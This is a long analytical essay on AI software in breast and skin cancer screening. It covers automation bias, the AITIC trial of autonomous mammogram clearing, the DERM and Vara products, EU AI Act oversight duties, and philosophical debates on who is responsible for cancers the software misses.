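The most common proposal is for clinicians to judge the image before seeing the software's result. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection against the software's influence, but his group's experiment provides little support for it. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested six breast radiologists on 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

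Radiologists who saw the wrong advice before reading the image followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Those who read the image first changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from reading first. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since some radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it.

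Clinicians who read images before seeing the software's output seem to keep most of their judgements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read mammograms alone, then reconsidered their answers with the software four weeks later. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Their sensitivity, judged against two experts' opinion instead of biopsy results, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group took a second look without the software, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the images again. Readers may also hold on to a mistaken first impression, an effect called anchoring, which *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes in breast imaging.

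The strongest argument for having clinicians read the image before they see the software's result may be that it leaves a record of their own opinion. A hospital can then count how often the software changed a decision for better or worse. The order of reading may also affect how jurors judge a missed cancer.

PRAIM's safety net is a practical version of this approach, since it alerted radiologists only after they had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. But the software also displayed its "normal" tags before radiologists read the images, which could encourage them to overlook cancers it had missed. A safer design might keep the alerts but hide the tags until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, although this would save less time.

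Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the software may also help. In the Milan experiment, this roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to about 17%. However, the researchers had altered the recommendations, and if the highlights still reflected the original analysis, the mismatch may have helped radiologists notice the errors. When software makes a real mistake, the highlight and the recommendation are likely to agree, and Pesapane warns that highlighting can then make the mistake more convincing.

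Training alone is unlikely to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in a language model's advice still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it. According to RSNA, Dratsch also recommends showing the probability of each result, teaching users how the system reaches it and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. These suggestions are sensible, but his experiment did not test them.

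Readers reject false marks more easily than they find unmarked cancers, so Taib and colleagues recommend that companies concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Lowering the software's threshold would do this, but it would also add marks. Readers in the experiment took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over those with none.

Hospitals could also use clinicians' time more selectively, for example by having dermatologists check only the proposed discharges closest to DERM's threshold and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, they would never find errors far from the threshold. At one cancer per 300 cases, though, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about three that dermatologists could be expected to find, so a service would need to combine results from many sites to learn much.

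## Autonomy: results issued with no clinician looking

When a clinician's check finds few cancers that the software missed, a health service may consider dropping the check for some patients. The software then issues an autonomous report, which is a result sent out without a clinician examining that patient's image. People still choose the threshold and monitor the system's overall performance.

An autonomous report could clear a patient or diagnose cancer. A wrong clearance is harder to correct than a wrong diagnosis, because only patients with a positive result go on to further tests. But clearing patients saves far more work, since, according to Vara, about 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

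DERM, for skin lesions, and Vara's software, for mammograms, both have European authorisation to clear patients without a clinician, but a clinician still reviews every case that the software flags as suspicious. Regulators have gone further outside cancer care. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting the result.

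### The AITIC trial

The most direct evidence on clearing mammograms comes from AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, which Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues report in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). It included 31,301 women who came for routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices through the breast.

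The trial used a paired design, applying two reading strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara version 1.7 gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because both strategies are tested on the same cancers, whereas in a randomised trial one group may have more cancers than the other by chance. Pairing also protected the women in AITIC, since two radiologists still read every examination in the standard strategy and no woman's result depended on the software alone.

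| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), but it also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had decided in advance to count recall as non-inferior if it rose by no more than 5%, and the whole confidence interval is above that limit. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall was non-inferior, but according to the study's abstract it was not.

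The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or about one for every seven additional recalls. Many programmes would consider that worthwhile, although some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. Detection of carcinoma in situ rose by 35%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by only 10.1%.

The gain in detection came from ordinary mammograms, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%.

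### Cancers in the unread examinations

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations with low scores, which no radiologist would have read in the AI strategy. Radiologists in the AI strategy read the other 13 women's examinations but did not find the cancer.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed using Transpara, the company's own product, to 54 missed without it. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

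The 11 cancers were among 19,917 unread examinations, a rate of about one in 1,800. With so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 1,000 and one in 3,600. Among the examinations that radiologists read in both strategies, about one in 47 had a cancer that at least one strategy found. The software therefore separated the two groups very well, but not perfectly.

These 11 cancers are a fair measure of how many the programme would have missed by leaving the low-risk examinations unread. That group probably included other cancers that appeared later as interval cancers, but two radiologists had also missed those, so autonomy would not have caused those misses. The trial can't show whether the AI strategy reduces interval cancers, because every woman had both kinds of reading and both had missed any cancer that appeared later.

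The trial combined two changes that a programme could make separately. Radiologists used the software on the riskier third of examinations, which accounted for all the extra cancers found, and no radiologist read the other two thirds, which could only cause cancers to be missed. If two radiologists had also read the low-risk examinations, as in the standard strategy, the programme would have found 239 cancers instead of 228. The rise in detection is therefore not evidence that autonomous clearing improves screening.

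The better argument for clearing is that those extra readings would find few cancers. Finding the 11 cancers would take 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer, compared with about 316 per cancer in standard reading as a whole. At PRAIM's median of 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal, that is about 16 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer found, and tomosynthesis takes longer to read. A screening programme short of radiologists might prevent more harm by using those hours to assess recalled women sooner.

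Having a single radiologist read all the low-risk examinations would be a cheaper but weaker safeguard. ScreenPoint Medical reports that in ten of the 11 women (91%), only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer. A single radiologist might therefore have found about six of the 11 cancers.

Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up less than half of the unread group. The rate was roughly one in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but the difference is a reason to test each kind of image separately. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations, in which a similar scheme would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the unread group contained 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found.

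AITIC tested one product at one screening unit, and it could not show how women or radiologists would behave if nobody actually read the low-risk images. A woman with a lump might wait longer to seek help if she trusted the software's result, or seek help sooner if she didn't.

### DERM: clearing skin lesions

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in adults whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected cancer. A member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens attachment. The software classifies it as melanoma, one of several carcinomas or precancerous conditions, an atypical mole or a benign lesion. According to NICE, the body that advises the NHS in England on new treatments and technologies, if a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns it to the more serious one.

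A patient whose lesion DERM classifies as benign can leave the urgent pathway without a clinician reviewing the photograph. The service sends the patient the result with advice to seek help if the lesion changes. For a suspected cancer or precancerous lesion, a dermatologist reviews the case online and decides what to do next. The algorithm doesn't update itself, so its behaviour should change only when the company releases a new version.

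DERM has a Class III CE mark, which indicates that it meets European Union rules for devices in the highest risk class. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* claims an accuracy of 99.8% in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists, but cites no study for either figure. If these are negative predictive values, two of every 1,000 people whom DERM clears have cancer, compared with 11 of every 1,000 whom dermatologists clear. For comparison, about 94% of all urgently referred patients have no skin cancer.

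A small error rate affects many people in a large service. NHS England estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway, which received more than 650,000 referrals in 2023–24. If every referral were suitable for DERM, it would clear about 195,000 people a year, and about 390 of them would have cancer even at the accuracy the company claims. The actual numbers would be lower because DERM is not suitable for everyone.

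NICE's recommendation is conditional. Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI skin cancer detection system for NHS use* (May 2025) reported that NHS services can use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence, after which NICE will decide whether to recommend it for routine use. NICE wants better evidence on DERM's accuracy and on whether it frees dermatologists' time. Its committee had at first recommended only further research.

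NICE and NHS England both call for a clinician to review the results of patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. The early results for these patients are good but few. NHS England also advises new sites to consider starting with a second read, in which a clinician checks DERM's results, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the service runs. It recommends that patients give informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

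These conditions are stricter than the device's authorisation. Skin Analytics says that DERM's authorisation covers autonomous discharge for all skin types, although its platform lets services add the review NICE asks for. The CE mark determines the uses for which the company may market DERM, while NICE and NHS England advise the health service on how to use it.

Skin Analytics argues that second reads create significant extra demand for specialists. NICE puts the cost of a second read by NHS staff at £8.20, on top of £30 for DERM's assessment. In the English evaluation of DERM, second reads found about one cancer for every 300 reads. At that rate, they would cost about £2,500 per cancer found, excluding further appointments for the many patients without cancer whose discharge the dermatologists overturn.

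### Vara: clearing mammograms

In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a Class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. The software can report a clearly normal screening mammogram without a radiologist reading it, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. The certificate applies only to organised screening, so it doesn't cover women who go to a clinic with symptoms. Vara says its product is the first breast AI with such a certificate.

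Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON, its monitoring system. ATMON sets the operating point for each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, the condition of the system, daily signs of its performance, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON automatically returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

This is a sensible safeguard against problems caused by new machines and faulty thresholds. It is less useful against a gradual rise in missed cancers, which can take years to show, so the automatic response may come too late for many women.

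Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and the software clears 60% of them. If a fault goes unnoticed for four weeks, the software will have cleared about 920 women. Returning to human reading protects the women screened afterwards, but somebody also has to reread those 920 mammograms. Vara's announcements do not mention this rereading.

Radiologists must also be available to take back the work done by the system. Returning from the AI strategy in AITIC to full double reading would multiply the number of readings by 2.75. A programme that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload would struggle to do this at short notice, and women might wait longer for their results.

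The published evidence for this use is also limited. Vara cites PRAIM as important support for the certificate, but The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested software that assisted radiologists, not autonomous triage, and that Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the product. AITIC did test autonomous clearing, but with Transpara. Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, states that neither the product's US clearance nor its European certificate covers that use. A screening programme that buys Vara's product can't assume it will perform as Transpara did in Córdoba.

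Certification allows Vara to sell the product for this purpose but doesn't require any screening programme to use it. Vara acknowledges that adoption of autonomous triage depends on national guidelines and will not be immediate.

### European device classes

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation divides devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Before a company can sell a device in any of these three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it.

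DERM is in Class III and Vara is in Class IIb, although both could wrongly clear a person who has cancer. The reason for the difference is not obvious. One possible reason is that DERM's patients already have a suspicious lesion and are much more likely to have cancer than women attending screening. The class does not reliably show whether software works alone. The Next Web reports that Vara's earlier products, which worked alongside radiologists, were also certified through the Class IIb route.

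### Human oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices are in this category if they need assessment by a notified body. The category would therefore include both DERM and Vara.

*Article 14*, the legal rule on human oversight published online by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is working badly, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

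None of this clearly requires a clinician to look at every image. The article requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It requires people to verify individual results only when a system remotely identifies people from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must then normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medical results.

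The power to reverse a particular result is harder to reconcile with autonomous reports, because clinicians cannot reverse results they have not seen. A programme could partly solve this by letting any woman or clinician request a human reading, and by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared mammograms. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, since the article requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate".

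Article 14 of the Act allows companies to build human oversight into the product, to specify measures for the user to carry out, or to do both. Vara reasonably describes the Act as requiring a human "on the loop", but its statement that oversight must be part of the system is too narrow. Vara's press release also states that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the Act will require. ATMON is software that can support human oversight, but people still have to understand its warnings and have the authority to act on them.

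The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or screening programme, chooses those people. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the instructions for use, and to monitor the system. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the company and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

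Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer may appear two or three years after the mammogram. Without the log, investigators might not be able to tell which software version cleared the woman, what score it gave or what threshold it applied.

Article 26 also requires some deployers to tell people that they are subject to an AI system, but only for a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that does not include medical devices as such. A woman whose mammogram no clinician read would therefore depend on other laws or the programme's own policy to find out. NHS England's advice on consent for DERM gives patients more information than this part of the Act would.

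### The delay to August 2028

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In September 2026, Vara's press release correctly stated that the Act "will require" human oversight, but its chief executive's post the same day described the requirement as already in force.

The duties will apply to a system already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 in any case. Cooley, another law firm, explains that companies can also keep selling new units of an existing model if its design stays materially the same. A product certified in 2026 could therefore avoid these duties for years, especially in private clinics.

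The rules may also change before they take effect. During negotiations over the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament proposed removing medical devices from the Act's main high-risk requirements. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that make it meaningful. The final amendment kept medical devices under the requirements but lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate those in device law.

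According to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, the European Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise device law would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later adopt specific rules for them. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, but it also wants rules on documentation and human oversight for hospitals that use high-risk devices. The proposal is not yet law.

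### The United States and Britain

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to market cancer-detection software for a particular purpose. The FDA clears most products because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device can use a route called De Novo, as the autonomous software IDx-DR did, so American device law doesn't rule out autonomous software in general.

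Mammography is also subject to a federal law of its own, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. Its regulations require physicians who interpret mammograms to meet standards for training and experience, and each written report must name the physician who interpreted the images. Software alone could not meet the naming requirement, so the government would probably have to change the rule before a clinic could issue autonomous mammogram reports, even if the FDA had cleared the software.

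Autonomy would also be a bigger step in American breast screening than in most European programmes. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so removing one reader from low-risk examinations would leave none. Most European programmes use two readers, so they could remove one and measure the effect before deciding whether to remove the other.

Britain has left the European Union, so the AI Act doesn't govern how the NHS uses software. Great Britain still accepts CE marks for medical devices, so DERM can be sold there. The NHS requires two readers for mammograms, and even in the EDITH trial at least one person will look at every image.

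British radiation law is a further obstacle to issuing mammogram results that no clinician has checked. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of each medical X-ray. The regulations give such tasks to people the employer has authorised, so a report from software alone would be hard to fit within them. DERM avoids the problem because it analyses ordinary photographs.

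### Who is named for an unread case

The rules name a clinician for the individual result only where a clinician has to examine the image.

| Use | Can software clear a patient alone? | Clinician named for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions in the English NHS (DERM) | Yes, under NICE's conditions | None in the guidance from NICE or NHS England |
| Mammograms in the European Union (Vara) | Certified, but subject to national guidelines | None in Vara's announcements or the AI Act's oversight rules |
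| Mammograms in the English NHS | No | The readers |
| Mammograms in the United States | No | The interpreting physician |

When software issues reports autonomously, people are responsible for the system rather than for each case. The manufacturer is responsible for the design and for meeting the conditions of the certificate. The hospital or screening programme decides whether to use the software and, under the AI Act, will have to appoint people to oversee it. Those people will be responsible for responding when the system performs badly, but not for examining each patient.

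This arrangement works reasonably well for a faulty threshold, because somebody has a clear duty to find and correct it. It is less clear what it offers a woman whose cancer the software missed while working as expected. If the software had performed as in AITIC, about one in 1,800 of the women it cleared would have had a cancer that double reading could have found. The manufacturer and the programme might both have known and accepted this rate, and the people overseeing the system would have had no reason to intervene. Allegretto reports that the AITIC researchers called for further study of the legal and safety questions of leaving low-risk examinations unread.

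## Responsibility: does uncertainty justify keeping a clinician answerable?

When software helps to clear a woman who has cancer, several people and organisations may be responsible in different ways. A radiologist may have contributed to the error without deserving blame. A hospital may owe the woman an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. The software's uncertainty is a better reason for some of these kinds of responsibility than for others.

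### Four senses of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Apart from legal liability, which has its own rules, they distinguish four senses:

- **Causing the outcome.** The actor's conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it.
- **Having a task.** The actor's role includes a job or duty connected with the outcome.
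- **Owing an explanation.** The actor contributed through a voluntary decision and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, so others may ask for reasons.
- **Being open to blame.** The actor owes an explanation and also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

In one example of a missed carcinoma, software gives a woman's mammogram a low score, so under the screening programme's rules only one radiologist reads it. The radiologist sees nothing suspicious and clears her. Fourteen months later the woman finds a lump, which proves to be an invasive carcinoma. Reviewers can see a faint mass in the same place on the old mammogram.

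| | Radiologist | Screening programme | Manufacturer | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the miss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task | Read the image | Set the threshold and reading rules, and allow enough time | Test the product and disclose its weaknesses | Score the image |
| Owes an explanation | Why she cleared the woman | Why one reader was enough | Why the product scores such cancers low | No |
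| Open to blame | If a careful reader would have recalled the woman | If it ignored signs of a problem | If it hid a known weakness | No |

Porter and colleagues exclude software from the last two senses because it can't choose to act differently. The radiologist, the programme and the manufacturer may all owe the woman an explanation even if none of them is to blame, for instance if most careful readers would also have cleared such a faint mass. People easily assume that whoever caused a harm is to blame for it. Porter and colleagues cite an NHS England document that advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because staff associate it strongly with blame.

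### The argument from uncertainty

The usual argument for keeping a clinician responsible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The software makes errors that it can't identify.
2. A clinician can catch some of these errors, or knows facts about the patient that the software lacks.
3. Somebody must answer to the patient for the result.
4. Therefore, the clinician should answer.

Software makes errors that its uncertainty estimates don't reveal, including cancers to which it gives a low probability with low uncertainty. Clinicians also make errors they can't identify, since a radiologist who overlooks a cancer doesn't know it. In the British test of Google's software, the first human reader missed more cancers than the software once the researchers counted those found later. A radiologist's errors are a good reason for a second reading, but nobody concludes from them that the second reader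 alone should answer for the result. Uncertainty is a reason to check the first reading, whether a person or a program did it.

Clinicians can catch some of the software's errors, and they may know about a lump or have earlier mammograms to compare. But they are much better at rejecting false alarms than at finding missed cancers, so a radiologist has considerable control over an unnecessary recall and less over a cancer that the software scored low. In the English evaluation of DERM, the dermatologists who checked its proposed discharges found very few cancers. It would be odd to hold them as fully responsible for the software's misses as for their own misses in patients they had examined from the start.

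The best-known argument that somebody must be answerable comes from the ethics of war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that respect for a person killed requires, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for the death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Patients have a similar claim to know what happened to them. But missing a carcinoma is a failure to prevent harm rather than a decision to kill, and Sparrow accepts that even in war there are accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

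*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, so society bears the loss. It is therefore reasonable to insist that somebody explain a missed cancer to the patient, but not that somebody must always be to blame.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. A second computer program might provide the check, and the screening programme might provide the explanation. To show that the clinician should also be blamed when the check fails, the argument also needs the premise that she had enough control over the result.

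### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame somebody who had little control over an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room did not directly display the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes, but they had acted on misleading instruments, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

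Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, see a similar danger in medicine. A liability sink absorbs legal responsibility that would otherwise fall on others. They argue that software which recommends a decision can reduce the clinician to a "sense-check", while patients still find it easiest to sue her or her employer. Medical Protection, a doctors' defence organisation quoted by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, says a clinician may face a claim for rejecting a correct recommendation or for following a wrong one.

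Serious errors can harm clinicians psychologically as well as legally. Some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, even when the organisation was mainly at fault. Learning from the error can help them recover, but Lawton and colleagues point out that this is difficult when nobody can explain why the software went wrong. Medical Economics (2025) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin expect assistive AI to add to clinicians' emotional strain unless hospitals and lawmakers provide more support.

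Lawton and colleagues think clinicians can fairly accept liability for decisions when they have real understanding and agency. They consider most radiology software closer to this ideal because it highlights areas for a radiologist to interpret and leaves the report to her. This description fits software that marks areas on a mammogram, but it fits less well when a low score means no second reader checks the images, or when the radiologist sees a "normal" tag before opening the image.

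According to Porter and colleagues, a fairly assigned task should be clear, suited to the setting, achievable with the available support, and compatible with the person's other duties. A hospital does not meet this standard if it tells a radiologist to catch every cancer the software misses, because no reader can do that. It also fails to meet the standard if it sets a pace that leaves no time for a proper search.

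### The responsibility gap

Matthias was concerned that blame might not fall fairly on anyone, whereas in a moral crumple zone it falls on the wrong person. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, so she accepts responsibility by using the machine as directed. If a machine learns its behaviour from data, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. When it causes harm, nobody may have had enough control to be responsible, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

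One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. The developers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms. Matthias argues that if the software wrongly diagnoses cancer in a healthy person, the programmer is not responsible, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error and made the limitation known.

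In a footnote, he considers having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, as most services using cancer software now do. He dismisses this because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Breast screening has shown that this is wrong, since the software in MASAI saved radiologists a great deal of reading even though experts were available. His objection is stronger where a service uses software to avoid a clinician's review altogether, as authorised products now allow for some skin lesions.

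Unpredictability is also less of a problem than Matthias suggests. He is most concerned about machines that keep learning during use, and DERM does not do this. Its maker can't predict every result, but it can measure how often the software is wrong. Matthias argues, however, that a statistic doesn't rule out error and therefore doesn't settle who is responsible.

That is true of an individual error, but not of the decision to accept a known error rate. A programme that leaves low-risk mammograms unread can't know which women's cancers it will miss, but it has chosen to accept some misses, so it owes those women a justification.

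Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a war crime. The programmer may have disclosed the risk and can't control what an autonomous system chooses. The commander doesn't choose its targets. The machine can't be punished, because punishment requires the capacity to suffer. Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval would avoid the problem only for a time, since military competition would favour weapons that act without it. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify the target, much as a radiologist may depend on an AI score.

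But Sparrow is describing future machines that act for reasons of their own. He compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Cancer-detection software is much more like artillery, and the programme that decides to use it is in the officer's position.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, deny that current medical AI creates a responsibility gap. Uncertainty is normal in medicine, and they compare an unexpected software error to an unforeseeable drug allergy. *Data over dialogue* (2025) disagrees about systems that monitor patients automatically, because clinicians, hospitals and developers may all lack meaningful control over them. It also predicts that some clinicians will use software as a "moral buffer" to avoid answering for their own errors.

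### Filling the gap

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance, which they call signing a "blank check". A clinician who signs off results she can't properly examine does something similar, but has little choice if her employer requires it. The director of a screening programme would be a better candidate to accept responsibility, because a director can change the threshold, hire more readers or stop using the product.

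Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead spreads responsibility through the military chain of command. The American Medical Association similarly proposes that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility in medicine. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which reports the proposal, ties each party's share to what it can know and control. The paper describes a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability given to each option, so that reviewers can retrace a missed diagnosis. The paper tests the system only on past cases, so its value in a real investigation is unknown.

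*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) proposes keeping the clinician as the accountable decision-maker but requiring those who design, approve and endorse a system to do more to justify its use. This is fairer than leaving the justification to a radiologist who had no part in choosing the product.

*Not someone, but something* (2025) describes how responsibility can spread across developers, regulators, hospitals and users until nobody clearly has to answer. A patient with a missed cancer could then spend months being sent from one to another. The hospital or screening programme can prevent this by agreeing to answer her first and then getting what it needs from the radiologist and the manufacturer. It is usually best placed to do this because it chose the software and holds her records.

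### Three thought experiments

Even software that was perfectly calibrated and read mammograms better than any doctor would clear a few women who have cancer. In reality, a less accurate reader might still catch some cancers the software misses. But if no doctor could improve the software's results by looking at the images, rereading a woman's mammogram would not reduce the remaining uncertainty about whether she has cancer.

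Residual uncertainty justifies involving a clinician only if she can do something about it, so uncertainty alone can't justify making her answerable for the reading. She might still ask about symptoms that aren't in the software's data. Somebody would also have to decide how low the probability of cancer must be before the software clears a woman, however accurate the software became.

If a hospital requires a doctor to sign every result but gives her only ten seconds for each, she might notice an obvious mass, but she can't search the whole image carefully or compare it with earlier ones. If she misses a faint cancer, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace, although she may have had a duty to report that it was unsafe.

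Now suppose she has five minutes for each case and chooses to spend ten seconds. This time she is to blame, although the signature and the missed cancer are the same. A signature therefore identifies who had the task but doesn't show how much control that person had.

Suppose a doctor distrusts the software and recalls every twentieth woman it clears, whatever the image looks like. If ten of 10,000 cleared women have cancer, she recalls 500 of the 10,000 and can expect to help about one woman with cancer per 1,000 recalls. If one of these recalls leads to an early diagnosis, the woman has good reason to be glad, but the doctor deserves little credit because she found the cancer by luck. Hundreds of healthy women have also had unnecessary tests.

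Suppose one doctor reads a mammogram carelessly, and her patient comes to no harm. Another doctor examines a mammogram carefully and agrees with the software that it is normal, but the patient has a cancer too faint for a careful reader to see. A hospital that judged these doctors only by the outcome would praise the careless one and blame the careful one. Philosophers call this difficulty of judging people by results they didn't control moral luck. To judge the doctors fairly, the hospital needs a record, made before anyone knew the result, of what each doctor saw and why she decided as she did.

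### Trust, explanation and the patient's values

A better argument for keeping a clinician answerable starts from what patients need besides an accurate result. It would apply even if she never corrected the software.

Patients need someone they can trust. According to *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), a clinician who knows a patient is relying on her acquires an obligation to that patient. Software can't have obligations, and blaming it for a fatal misdiagnosis would make no sense. *Not someone, but something* adds that clinicians are trained to take responsibility, and that professional codes, licensing and the law reinforce this.

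Patients also need reasons if they are to share in decisions about their care. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that respecting people means giving them reasons they can assess, which is difficult when nobody can follow how the software reached its result. They also present the opposing view of the philosopher Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Sparrow and Hatherley accept that reliability may be enough if only medical outcomes matter, but think medicine is also a relationship between people.

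London's point weakens the case for requiring explainable software, but not the case for keeping a clinician answerable. A clinician who cannot explain why a network gave a score of 62 instead of 40 can still explain what the score means, how often such results are wrong, what she saw herself and what the patient could do next.

The patient's values matter most after the software flags a suspicious finding. Suppose it gives two women with the same specks of calcium the same 3% probability of cancer. One is 52 and wants a biopsy because she would worry constantly without it. The other is 84, has severe heart disease and would rather leave a slow-growing lesion alone. The right decision may be different for each woman.

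These are strong reasons for a clinician to talk to the patient, but weak reasons for one to look at every image. In the English programme, a woman with a normal result never meets the people who read her mammogram, so there is little personal trust to protect. The argument applies much better to the responsible assessor at the clinic. Women whom the software clears without a human reading could have a named clinician to contact with questions or symptoms.

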